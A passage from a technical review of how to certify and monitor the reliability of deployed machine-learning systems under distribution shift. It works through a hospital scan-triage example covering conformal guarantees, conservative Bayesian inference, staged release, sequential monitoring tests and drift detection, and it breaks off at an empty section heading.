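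The guarantee requires that the system be told of each miss before it sorts the next scan. The certificate gives the radiologist 24 hours, so in the worst case the model could miss findings on all 200 scans of a single day before the first correction. The system can also meet the guarantee by marking every scan urgent, so a certificate would have to limit how often it may do that. Finally, the system targets a 1% miss rate rather than the lowest rate it could achieve, so after a long run without a miss, it raises its threshold until misses return.

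The system cannot meet the strict definition, because it reacts only after a miss and the limit on misses can never fall below one. A long-run average also does not show when the errors occur. Sixty misses in one day followed by 29 days with none give the same average as two misses every day.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that the earlier short-term result relied on three assumptions that are unreasonable to expect in practice, including that the size of the shift is known. Its own short-term result does not need them, but an assessor must still assume that coverage changes smoothly with the working error rate to turn that result into a statement about coverage at a particular moment.

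*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a tight guarantee on the average error rate can make individual predictions worse. Suppose a method must keep its average error rate over T steps within κ/T^β of the target α on every possible sequence of data, where κ is a constant. If β is at most 1/2, the method can do this with essentially no loss when the data turn out to be stable. Above 1/2, its error probability at individual steps has to stray further from the target. Even a perfectly set threshold produces errors at random, and their count has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), or about 8 misses in 6,000 scans at a 1% rate. A method that must keep its count closer to the target than that has to move its threshold away from the correct value. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, the tightest guarantee. Gui and colleagues achieve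 the best possible trade-off with ordinary conformal prediction that intervenes only when the average error rate is about to break its limit.

### What repairs cost in one experiment

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how different kinds of shift affect a certificate. They studied systems that answer only when a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise hand the case over. The certificate covers precision, the share of given answers that are correct. They set a target of 0.90, fixed the score and the candidate thresholds beforehand, and used an exact binomial test on fresh labelled cases.

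Such a certificate can be hard to get even without a shift. A system that gets 5% of its answers wrong needs 179 answered test cases for an 80% chance of passing with 95% confidence. Certifying 50 groups of cases at once raises this to 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if 9% of the answers are wrong. In a test on a language model choosing software tools, the certified system could act on 79% of requests at a target of 0.80 but only 17% at 0.90. With a separate certificate for each of four tool categories, it could act on only 41% and 9%. Merging groups can help, but Priye and colleagues found that planning the mergers from estimated error rates achieved almost none of the gain possible with the true rates.

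The shift experiments used CLINC150, a collection of user requests that a model has to sort by intent, including out-of-scope requests that fit none of the intents. The researchers tested five trained models on 11 scenarios they had fixed in advance, repeating each scenario 30 times per model. In some scenarios, out-of-scope requests became more common, which is a label shift. In the others, the researchers turned a share of confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests, which is a concept shift.

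When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, precision under the old threshold fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the true frequency of out-of-scope requests brought precision back to 0.935, which met the target, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With an estimated frequency, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 0.867, below the target. That is about 91 wrong answers per 1,000 requests, compared with 30 using the true frequency.

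Reweighting did not help with the concept shift because the inputs had not changed, so every weight was 1. When 5% of the confident correct answers were turned into errors, the researchers had to recalibrate on newly labelled cases, which gave a precision of 0.913 with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, the system could not be certified in any repetition and answered no requests.

They also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. For a concept shift of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Users will already have received wrong answers by the time such a monitor reacts. All of these shifts were artificial, so the results don't show how often they occur in practice.

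### Who can vouch for the limit

Every guarantee for a future month, except the adaptive one, requires stating the size or form of a shift that hasn't happened yet. The hospital could try to do this from its own history. If it measured D for each of the past 19 months, and the next month were exchangeable with them, there would be a 5% chance that the next D would exceed all 19. But this replaces the assumption that scans are exchangeable with the assumption that months are, which a pandemic or a new coding system breaks just as easily.

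The measurement is also too coarse for a strict certificate. If the hospital sorted its scans into 50 kinds and compared each month's scans with a large archive, chance alone would produce a D of about 0.008, varying by nearly 0.002 from month to month. To keep R(30 days) at 0.90, D has to stay below about 0.00001, so the hospital could not tell whether it had met that limit even after the month was over.

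Engineers always certify within declared limits, and such a certificate is still useful when conditions may change if somebody can check the limits before the system acts. A bridge's weight limit works even though a heavier lorry might arrive, because an official can weigh the lorry and turn it away. Similarly, the hospital can check which scanner produced an image and how old the patient is, and send any scan outside the limits straight to a radiologist. It can even enforce a limit on the mix of patients by letting the model sort no more than a set number of scans a day from patients over 75.

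A limit on D, by contrast, applies to a whole month of scans, so the hospital can't enforce it by turning away individual scans that exceed it. The hospital can replace it with limits on groups it can recognise, but these don't cover changes within a group, such as a new illness among patients of the same age on the same scanner.

Only people who control the source of a change can guarantee a limit on it. The equipment manager can promise that no new scanner will go into use before 31 March, and the head of radiology can promise not to revise the criteria for an urgent finding. Neither can promise anything about which patients will fall ill.

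## Carrying old evidence over to new conditions

When conditions change, an assessor usually has a long record from the old conditions and some reason to think that the new ones are similar or easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that current practice is often to reuse either all of this record or none of it. Reusing all of it can make an assessor overconfident, and discarding it wastes evidence that was hard to collect. If the hospital opened its clinic for patients over 75 after sorting 350,000 scans without a miss, it would have to either act as if nothing had changed or start another test of nearly five years.

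Bayesian inference lets an assessor give old evidence partial weight, based on her belief about how the new conditions compare with the old. The difficulty is finding beliefs she can defend.

### The lowest confidence that fits the beliefs

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, which gives a probability to every range of values that p might have. Her evidence rarely supports that much detail, yet the detail can decide the result. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give an example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a flat prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be free of failures. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to p being below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The lowest chance compatible with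 those three probabilities reaches 99% only after 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many, because the rest of the flat prior's detail is no longer assumed.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers introduced in 2011, does without the shape. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states a few beliefs about p that she can defend.
2. She admits every prior that satisfies those beliefs.
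3. She updates each of these priors on the test record with Bayes' theorem.
4. She reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them gives.

There are infinitely many priors to check, but a short argument often finds the worst one. In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is 75% sure that p is at most 10^−5, and the claim is that p is at most 10^−4. The worst prior puts the 75% at exactly 10^−5, because that is where a clean record is least likely without contradicting her belief. It puts the other 25% just above 10^−4, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After n tests without a failure, her confidence in the claim is at least

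0.75(1 − 10^−5)^n / [0.75(1 − 10^−5)^n + 0.25(1 − 10^−4)^n].

This comes to 0.88 after 10,000 tests and 0.95 after about 20,500. The zero-failure bound would require 30,000 tests, although its 95% refers to how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not to the assessor's degree of belief.

The hospital could do the same for its strict target of 8.5 misses per million scans. If its assessor were 75% sure beforehand that the model is at least ten times better than the target, she would need about 240,000 clean scans instead of 350,000. If she were 90% sure, she would need about 97,000, or 16 months of scans.

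The worst prior is the most pessimistic one consistent with what she has said, and she doesn't have to believe it. Salako and Muhammad point out that it depends on the claim and the record. A result that is conservative for one claim may therefore not be conservative for another.

### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this method to a self-driving vehicle that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The vehicle and the roads stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness and dense traffic changes. The evidence is a number of traffic scenarios, n_A in winter and n_B in summer, all without a failure. X_A and X_B are the unknown failure probabilities per scenario in winter and summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

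- She is 80% sure that X_A is at most 1 in 10,000.
- She is 80% sure that X_B is at most 1 in 10,000.
- She is 90% sure that X_B is no higher than X_A, so that summer is no worse than winter.

The claim is that X_B is at most 1 in 1,000. For given values of X_A and X_B, the chance of the clean record is

L = (1 − X_A)^n_A · (1 − X_B)^n_B.

For a given prior, the confidence in the claim is the share of the average of L that comes from cases where the claim is true. The method then looks for the joint prior that satisfies all three beliefs and gives the lowest confidence.

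Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so one summer scenario is worth about eight winter ones.

The paper is short and omits its proof, referring to similar ones in earlier work. The figure of 0.899 also appears to be too high for a lower bound. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs exactly:

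| Prior probability | X_A (winter) | X_B (summer) | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 | 82% |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | the same | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0% |

The claim is true in the first and last rows, and confidence in it is only 0.847. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, confidence would drop to about 0.755, because a longer perfect winter record makes the second row more probable, and in that row the vehicle never fails in winter but does badly in summer. The calculation may have relied on a further restriction that the paper doesn't state. Without one, the three beliefs guarantee less confidence than the paper reports, and more winter evidence doesn't always raise that confidence.

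The argument depends mostly on the belief that summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support this belief by comparing how often adverse scenarios occur: 14% of the time in winter and 9% in summer. This evidence is relevant, but it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to list. Suppose the vehicle fails in one of every 1,000 listed adverse scenarios and in no others. Its failure probability is then 1.4 in 10,000 in winter and 0.9 in 10,000 in summer. But if 1% of summer scenarios involve large groups of cyclists, which the vehicle never met in winter, and it fails in 1% of those, the summer figure rises to 1.9 in 10,000, which is higher than the winter figure even though the listed hazards are rarer in summer.

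The belief that reliability will be no worse than before is also hard to justify when conditions become more difficult. An assessor with a summer record could hardly claim it for winter, and the hospital would have the same trouble with its clinic for older patients or with an influenza season that doubles the share of urgent scans. The belief would be easier to defend if the hospital stopped scanning a difficult group of patients.

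### Releasing a system in stages

A confidence in p must still be turned into a claim about a period of time. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future and use it to decide how fast to release a system. In their method, which they call confidence bootstrapping, the operator starts on a small scale. A failure-free record then justifies a certain amount of further operation, and if that goes well too, the longer record justifies more.

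Its simplest version needs one belief, which is that with probability P the system has no dangerous faults at all, so that its failure probability q is zero. The assessor says nothing about q if there are faults. After T_past demands without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next T_fut is at least the minimum, over all values of q, of

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T_past + T_fut)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T_past].

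The worst q is an intermediate value, because a system with a high q would probably have failed already and one with a low q will probably survive the next period too. If P is 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the worst faulty system had a 69% chance of surviving the past period and has a 16% chance of surviving the future one. The overall chance of no failure in the future period is then 0.94. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper contains this formula as a special case and extends it to assessors who can state several beliefs or whose system has already failed.

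The table shows how confident we must be that a system is faultless to conclude that it has a 95% chance of no failure. The last column is for a fleet to which a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | P needed | Calendar time this lasts with a growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
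| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.05 |

With a growing fleet, total operation increases with the square of time. If past operation justifies k times as much again, the fleet will complete that further operation in only √(k + 1) − 1 times the length of the past period. With k = 5, a year of clean operation covers about another year and a half, instead of the five years it would cover if the fleet stayed the same size.

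Bishop and colleagues give the example of vehicles built for a restricted site, such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident. This gives 120 vehicle-months of evidence, which at k = 5 justifies another 600. The five vehicles alone would take ten years to use these up, but if the factory delivers ten more vehicles a month, they last only about ten months. Delivering three a month for the first year keeps the horizon at or above 15.4 months. The operator can therefore decide how much warning it wants before its evidence runs out and set the production rate accordingly.

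The last row of the table shows the method's limit. To predict reliability over a period 100 times as long as the record, an assessor has to be about 95% sure before she starts, and the record adds almost nothing to her confidence.

Few people could claim a substantial chance that a complex machine-learning system is perfect, so Bishop and colleagues also consider a belief that q is below some very small value. If the hospital's assessor were 82% sure that the model misses at most one finding in a million scans, 30 clean days would support an R of about 0.945 for the next 30 days. With a flat prior, an R of 0.95 would require 570 clean days. But the assessor would need grounds for being 82% sure, and reaching that confidence through testing, starting from a flat prior, would take about 1.7 million clean scans, or 23 years.

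The belief also limits how much reliability the assessor can claim. If she can say only that p is at most one in 100,000, the lowest R(30 days) compatible with her beliefs stays below about 0.94, however many years pass without failure. She can raise that limit only with other evidence that supports a stricter belief.

In the simplest version, a single failure disproves the assessor's only prior belief, and the chance of future success she can guarantee falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad show that she can recover some of that guarantee if she stated enough beliefs beforehand about systems that are good but imperfect.

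After a failure, developers usually fix the fault, discard the old test record and start a new test. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the old record, count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the flat prior from their comparison, a system that fails once needs 9,229 demands in total, so one that failed on its 100th demand would need 9,129 more. If it started afresh, it would need only 4,602 more.

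### How doubt affects a very low figure

An assessor who accepts a very low failure probability could still be wrong about it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that she should include this possibility in the risk. Suppose she has a probability p_L that the claimed figure q_L is right, and that the failure probability is at most q_H if it is wrong. The risk on the next demand is then at most

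p_L · q_L + (1 − p_L) · q_H.

An assessor might be 90% certain that an aircraft's accident probability is 10^−7 per flight and allow a 10% chance that it is 10^−2. The formula gives a risk of about 10^−3 for the next flight, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% chance, so halving the doubt would halve the risk, while improving the claim from 10^−7 to 10^−9 would make no practical difference. In Bishop and colleagues' own example, an assessor is 99% sure of 10^−9 and allows a 1% chance of 10^−3, which gives a risk of about 10^−5.

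The value of q_H is a guess, and the answer is nearly proportional to it. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out wrong, and by how much. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to show that such assessments can occasionally be badly wrong. Leaving q_H out amounts to assuming that the assessor can't be mistaken, so even a rough value seems better.

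Accident-free operation reduces the risk by making high values of q_H hard to believe, but only slowly. If the assessor is 80% sure of 10^−5, it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 10^−4.

Doubt has a smaller effect on a claim about a whole month, because the strict definition counts a month with ten misses the same as a month with one. If the hospital's assessor is 95% sure that R(30 days) is at least 0.95, the overall chance of a month without a miss is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Her 5% doubt can include both the chance that conditions change and the chance of mistakes in the testing.

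### Clean records that lower confidence

The calculations so far treat demands as independent, so a clean record always counts in the system's favour. It may not if the assessor allows for correlation between demands. Salako and Zhao describe this correlation with two numbers, the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure is followed directly by another. Demands are independent when λ equals x, and failures and successes come in runs when λ is higher. If λ = 1, the first result repeats forever, so a million successes are no more informative than one.

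Take again the assessor who is 75% sure that p is at most 10^−5 and wants to show that it is at most 10^−4. If she also allows a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated, her lowest confidence changes as follows:

| Tests without a failure | Tests certainly independent | 1% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 0.935 |
| 55,000 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| 200,000 | practically 1 | 0.91 |
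| 400,000 | practically 1 | 0.58 |

After about 55,000 tests, further success lowers her confidence because it increasingly suggests that the results are not independent. A system with p = 10^−5 has only a 2% chance of passing 400,000 independent tests without a failure, but a system whose results all repeat the first one would almost certainly pass them all, even if its p is too high.

Salako and Zhao give practical reasons why a poor system might produce such a record. The test cases may be easier than the real ones, or the method of checking the answers may miss failures. At the hospital, for example, radiologists may miss the same findings as the model.

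The decline depends on what the assessor believes about good systems. If she thinks the system may be perfect, she would expect a long clean record, so her confidence doesn't fall. It still can't reach certainty. With a 70% belief in perfection and a 1% chance of correlation, it levels off at about 0.986. A few isolated failures can even help in the long run, because they show that the results vary and that the tests can detect a failure. In earlier work on a reactor protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

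### Records that leave out the type of failure

Old records often contain less detail than an assessor would like because they were collected for another purpose. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. The assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the total failure probability is no more than about 10^−10, and she wants 95% confidence in a less strict limit.

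As long as the monitor doesn't fail, it makes no difference whether the log would have recorded the type of failure. The difference appears after the first one. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence, and then fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore that confidence depends on what the assessor knows:

- If the log records only that a failure occurred, she needs about 10 billion.
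- If the log gives the type, and she believes that even a good monitor has some minimum probability of each type, she needs about 10 trillion.
- If the log gives the type, and she believes only that the total failure probability has some minimum, no number is enough.

In the last case, the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that fails only by intervening needlessly. Under the worst prior, every good monitor is of this kind, so a single failure to intervene rules them all out. An assessor who doesn't know which type of failure occurred can't rule them out, so she ends up more confident despite having less information.

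The first calculation is too optimistic, even though all three report the lowest confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees a lower bound only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. To address this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the result for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and report the lowest. The hospital could avoid the problem by recording what kind of finding the model missed, such as a brain bleed or a fracture, and not only that it missed one.

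### What has to stay the same

Nearly all of these methods depend on a stable operational profile within each setting. Confidence bootstrapping requires the probability of failure to stay the same from the first past demand to the last future one. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating summer driving as a sample of winter driving, and note that a single test vehicle cannot practically sample every region where the future fleet will operate. For frequently updated vehicles, they would apply the method only between updates, unless the developer can convincingly show that an update did not reduce safety.

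Salako and Muhammad's 2025 worst-case predictions make the same assumption, and their 2026 paper limits its results to the time between significant updates or changes of environment. Salako and Zhao drop the independence assumption but still assume a constant average failure probability. The winter-to-summer method allows one change, at a known time, between two fixed profiles. Only the formula for doubt about the next demand does not require a stable profile, because the assessor can include a possible change in q_H, but she does need stability if she uses past operation to reduce that doubt.

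The hospital also has to issue its certificate on day 0, before it has any scans from the new conditions. This is like having no summer scenarios in the vehicle example. Under the prior in the table above, 1,000 clean winter scenarios would then raise the assessor's confidence from an initial 0.80 to 0.82.

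## Monitoring in operation and certificates that lapse

Once the month begins, the hospital can learn about the new conditions from each day's scans and the radiologists' readings of them. A conditional certificate specifies a given level of reliability only while the stated conditions hold, and it lapses when a monitor detects from this information that they no longer hold.

The hospital could add this clause to its draft:

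> A radiologist, not the model, sorts any scan that comes from a scanner other than A or B, that shows a patient under 18, or that the familiarity check flags. The certificate lapses if anyone changes the model or its alarm threshold, if a scan goes unread for more than 24 hours, or if the error test raises an alarm. After a lapse, radiologists read all scans in order of arrival.

Ordinary software can check the scanner, the patient's age and the model version before the model sorts a scan. Older safety systems rely on similar checks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of nuclear plants, where protection systems enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the core in detail. The familiarity check estimates statistically whether an image resembles those in the archive. The error test compares the model's output with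 the radiologists' readings, so it works only after the model has acted. The fallback protects patients after an alarm, but urgent cases then wait their turn.

A conditional certificate can be true but useless. For example, if the monitor raised an alarm every morning, the model would have no failures because it would never be used. The hospital therefore also needs to know how likely the certificate is to last 30 days if nothing changes, and how many findings the model may miss between a change and the alarm.

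The automatic lapse matters because alarms often lead to no action. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that there are no well-accepted monitoring standards and that people still have to review and repair systems by hand after automated detection. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) finds that even recent detection methods are not connected to any operational response.

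### Tests that stay valid however often anyone looks

Suppose the hospital runs a separate statistical test on each day's scans, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 days in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Repeatedly testing all the scans collected so far also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard lower bound that is wrong 10% of the time when computed once. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the computations prevents this but makes the test much less sensitive.

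Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a test that allows constant checking:

1. Before deployment, use labelled data to compute an upper bound U on the model's error rate.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t is greater than U + ε, where ε is the increase the user will tolerate.

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so all of them are true at once with a stated probability. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the whole sequence of L_t has another 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the monitoring never ends. The cases must be independent, but conditions may keep changing in any way.

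One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the hospital model has missed urgent findings on 1% of scans, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.02/0.01, or 2, and each scan without a miss multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the average factor is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

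so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20. The hospital can therefore look after every scan, raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

Because the test measures errors, it does not raise an alarm for changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a network's error rose by more than 10%. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

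### How long an alarm takes

If the miss rate does rise to 2%, the logarithm of the stake grows with each label by an average of

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039.

The information per label is 0.0039, so the stake reaches 20 after about ln 20/0.0039, or 765 labels. No test with a 5% false-alarm limit can have an average delay shorter than that. This test takes slightly longer because the last miss usually pushes the stake past 20.

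The table gives the same calculation for other rates, with the bet adjusted to each rate. It leaves out the time radiologists need to read the scans.

| Miss rate after rising from 1% | Labels before the alarm | Delay with 200 labels a day | Extra misses | Delay with 10 labels a day | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,737 | 14 days | 14 | 274 days | 274 |
| 2% | 765 | 4 days | 8 | 77 days | 153 |
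| 3% | 228 | 1 day | 5 | 23 days | 91 |
| 5% | 73 | under 1 day | 3 | 7 days | 58 |

Under the looser definition of failure, which allows 120 misses a month, the monitor works well if radiologists check every scan. If the miss rate doubled on day 1, the model would miss about 15 findings in the four days before the alarm, 8 of them because of the change. If radiologists checked only 10 scans a day, the certificate would usually expire before the alarm. Having too few labels is also why Priye and colleagues' monitor, which labelled 5% of traffic, rarely detected a small concept shift.

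Choosing which scans to check can shorten the delay. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that random sampling is inefficient when errors are very rare, and proposes dividing cases into groups and sampling some more heavily. Suppose half of the hospital model's misses are among the tenth of scans that score closest to the alarm threshold. The miss rate in that group is then 5%, and it doubles to 10% if the overall rate doubles. Ten checks a day within this group would detect the change in about 15 days instead of 77. But the hospital would have to sample some other scans too, because new kinds of misses might occur far below the threshold.

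The delay of 765 labels also assumes that the change comes on day 1. While the rate stays at 1%, the stake shrinks, and after 15 days it is typically below 1/10,000. If the rate then doubled, the stake would take about 16 days to recover and reach 20, and the certificate would expire first. The hospital can avoid this by dividing its stake into 30 parts and starting to bet with one more part each day. The total is still a fair bet, and the delay is about 8 days, or 16 extra misses, whenever the change comes.

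A second assumption is that the hospital knows the old miss rate. The earlier test on 2,000 scans showed only that the rate was at most about 1.45%. Distinguishing a miss rate of 2% from one of 1.45% takes about 3,200 labels, or 16 days if every scan is checked.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, measured detection delays for a faster test that builds on conformal prediction. The test works by placing bets on how each new case's score ranks among the old ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the bets have no expected profit. After a harmful change, bad scores become more common and the stake tends to grow. On data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, this test raised an alarm an average of 116 to 190 cases after a concept shift, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the same 1% limit on false alarms. These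 delays don't apply to the hospital, because the delay depends on how much harm a change does. For a related test, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in the model's average loss.

The simplest version of the ranking test also reacts to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the old cases to match the new inputs, and raise an alarm only if reweighting can't account for the new scores. In an experiment on medical spending, the mix of patients changed but the prediction ranges still contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time. Only the unweighted test raised an alarm. A separate test on the inputs alone helps find the cause of an alarm. If the inputs look the same as before, the correct answers have probably changed.

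The weighted test would not be enough for the hospital's certificate. Prinster and colleagues' system can widen its prediction ranges when difficult cases become more common, but the hospital model has a fixed threshold. If the model missed more findings in older patients and those patients became more common, reweighting could account for the change and prevent an alarm while the failure rate rose. The method's false-alarm guarantee also originally omitted an assumption, that new data may depend on which past values occurred but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues later added it and report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

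### Monitoring with few labels or none

Many users can't get correct answers as quickly as the hospital does. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors on its 22 input features did not reliably signal the drift and produced sporadic alerts even before it began. A detector that used correct answers worked if they came at once and lagged if they came a week late. When they came a month late, it never raised an alarm during the simulation.

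Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the common practice of monitoring only the inputs doesn't show how a change affects the model. They reproduce the observed change in old data with known answers and measure the model's performance on that data. The method requires knowing whether the population changed or a fault in the data pipeline altered the inputs, because the two can look the same.

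Another approach estimates the model's accuracy from its own confidence. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these estimates become biased, usually upward, when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict the monitored model's errors. The alarm depends on how often the second model predicts a large error. Its predictions can be inaccurate as long as they mostly rank large errors above small ones. In their experiments, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still identified 40% to 90% of the large ones. Usually no more than about a quarter of its warnings were wrong, though in some cases 40% were.

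The false-alarm guarantee requires that wrong warnings don't become more common after deployment, which nobody can verify without labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use the model's own uncertainty instead of a second model. Their weaker assumption allows wrong warnings to become more common if the method also misses at least as many large errors. But no method that uses only inputs can detect a change that doesn't affect them, such as the new head of radiology's stricter reading of lung clots.

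A few labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the cases that nobody has checked. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

(disagreement between the two models on unchecked cases) + (true error − disagreement on checked cases).

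The second term corrects for the second model's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average however bad that model is. A better second model only makes the estimate more precise. In an image test with one checked and 15 unchecked cases per step, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. Zhang and colleagues' method raised an alarm near step 760, compared with step 800 for a method using labels alone. A method without labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms near steps 500 and 530, respectively.

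The savings are modest, and both tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The hospital would save even less if its second model tended to miss the same findings as the first.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A familiarity check runs before the model acts, so it can prevent a miss. If a new group of patients had the same effect as the new scanner in the earlier example, R(30 days) would fall from 0.95 to about 0.895. If the check sent 90% of their scans to a radiologist, R would rise to about 0.945.

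The share of new scans that any such check flags can exceed the share of ordinary scans it flags by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. If that distance is 0.3 and the check flags 1% of ordinary scans, it can flag at most 31% of the new ones. Looking at many scans together makes a change easier to detect, but by then the model has already sorted some of them.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eight methods detect a harmful change from a small batch of unlabelled inputs. The paper's own method, D3M, samples many alternative versions of the model's last layer that are plausible given the training data. It raises an alarm if any of them disagrees with the model on unusually many new inputs. The table shows how often the methods detected the change with the false-alarm rate set at 10%.

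| Data | Worst to best method, 10 inputs | Worst to best method, 50 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 9% to 38% | 27% to 98% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs of the same ten classes | 2% to 40% | 4% to 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 3% to 97% | 23% to 99% | 99% |

On the new photographs, which differ only subtly from the old ones, five of the eight methods detected the change at most 12% of the time even with 50 inputs, about as often as they would raise a false alarm when nothing had changed. The best method also varied by dataset, so the hospital couldn't choose one reliably without knowing what change to expect. But D3M avoided unnecessary alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy hardly fell.

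### When the first failure is too many

Under the hospital's strict definition, a single missed finding is a failure, so an alarm that follows a miss comes too late. Suppose the miss rate rises tenfold, from 8.5 to 85 per million scans. In a betting test for this change, each miss multiplies the stake by ten, so the stake can't reach the alarm threshold of 20 before the second miss. The alarm would take about 25,000 scans on average, or four months. The hospital could instead suspend the model after the first miss, but the month would already count as a failure.

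The same applies to any system whose first failure could be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that recovering and learning from failures is a reasonable strategy only where some failures are acceptable. For other systems, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses. The hospital could count urgent scans that score just above the alarm threshold, and stop using the model if they became more common. This might give a warning before the first miss, but only if the change lowers scores gradually. A new kind of finding that the model can't detect at all would produce no near misses.

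### A simple guard around the model

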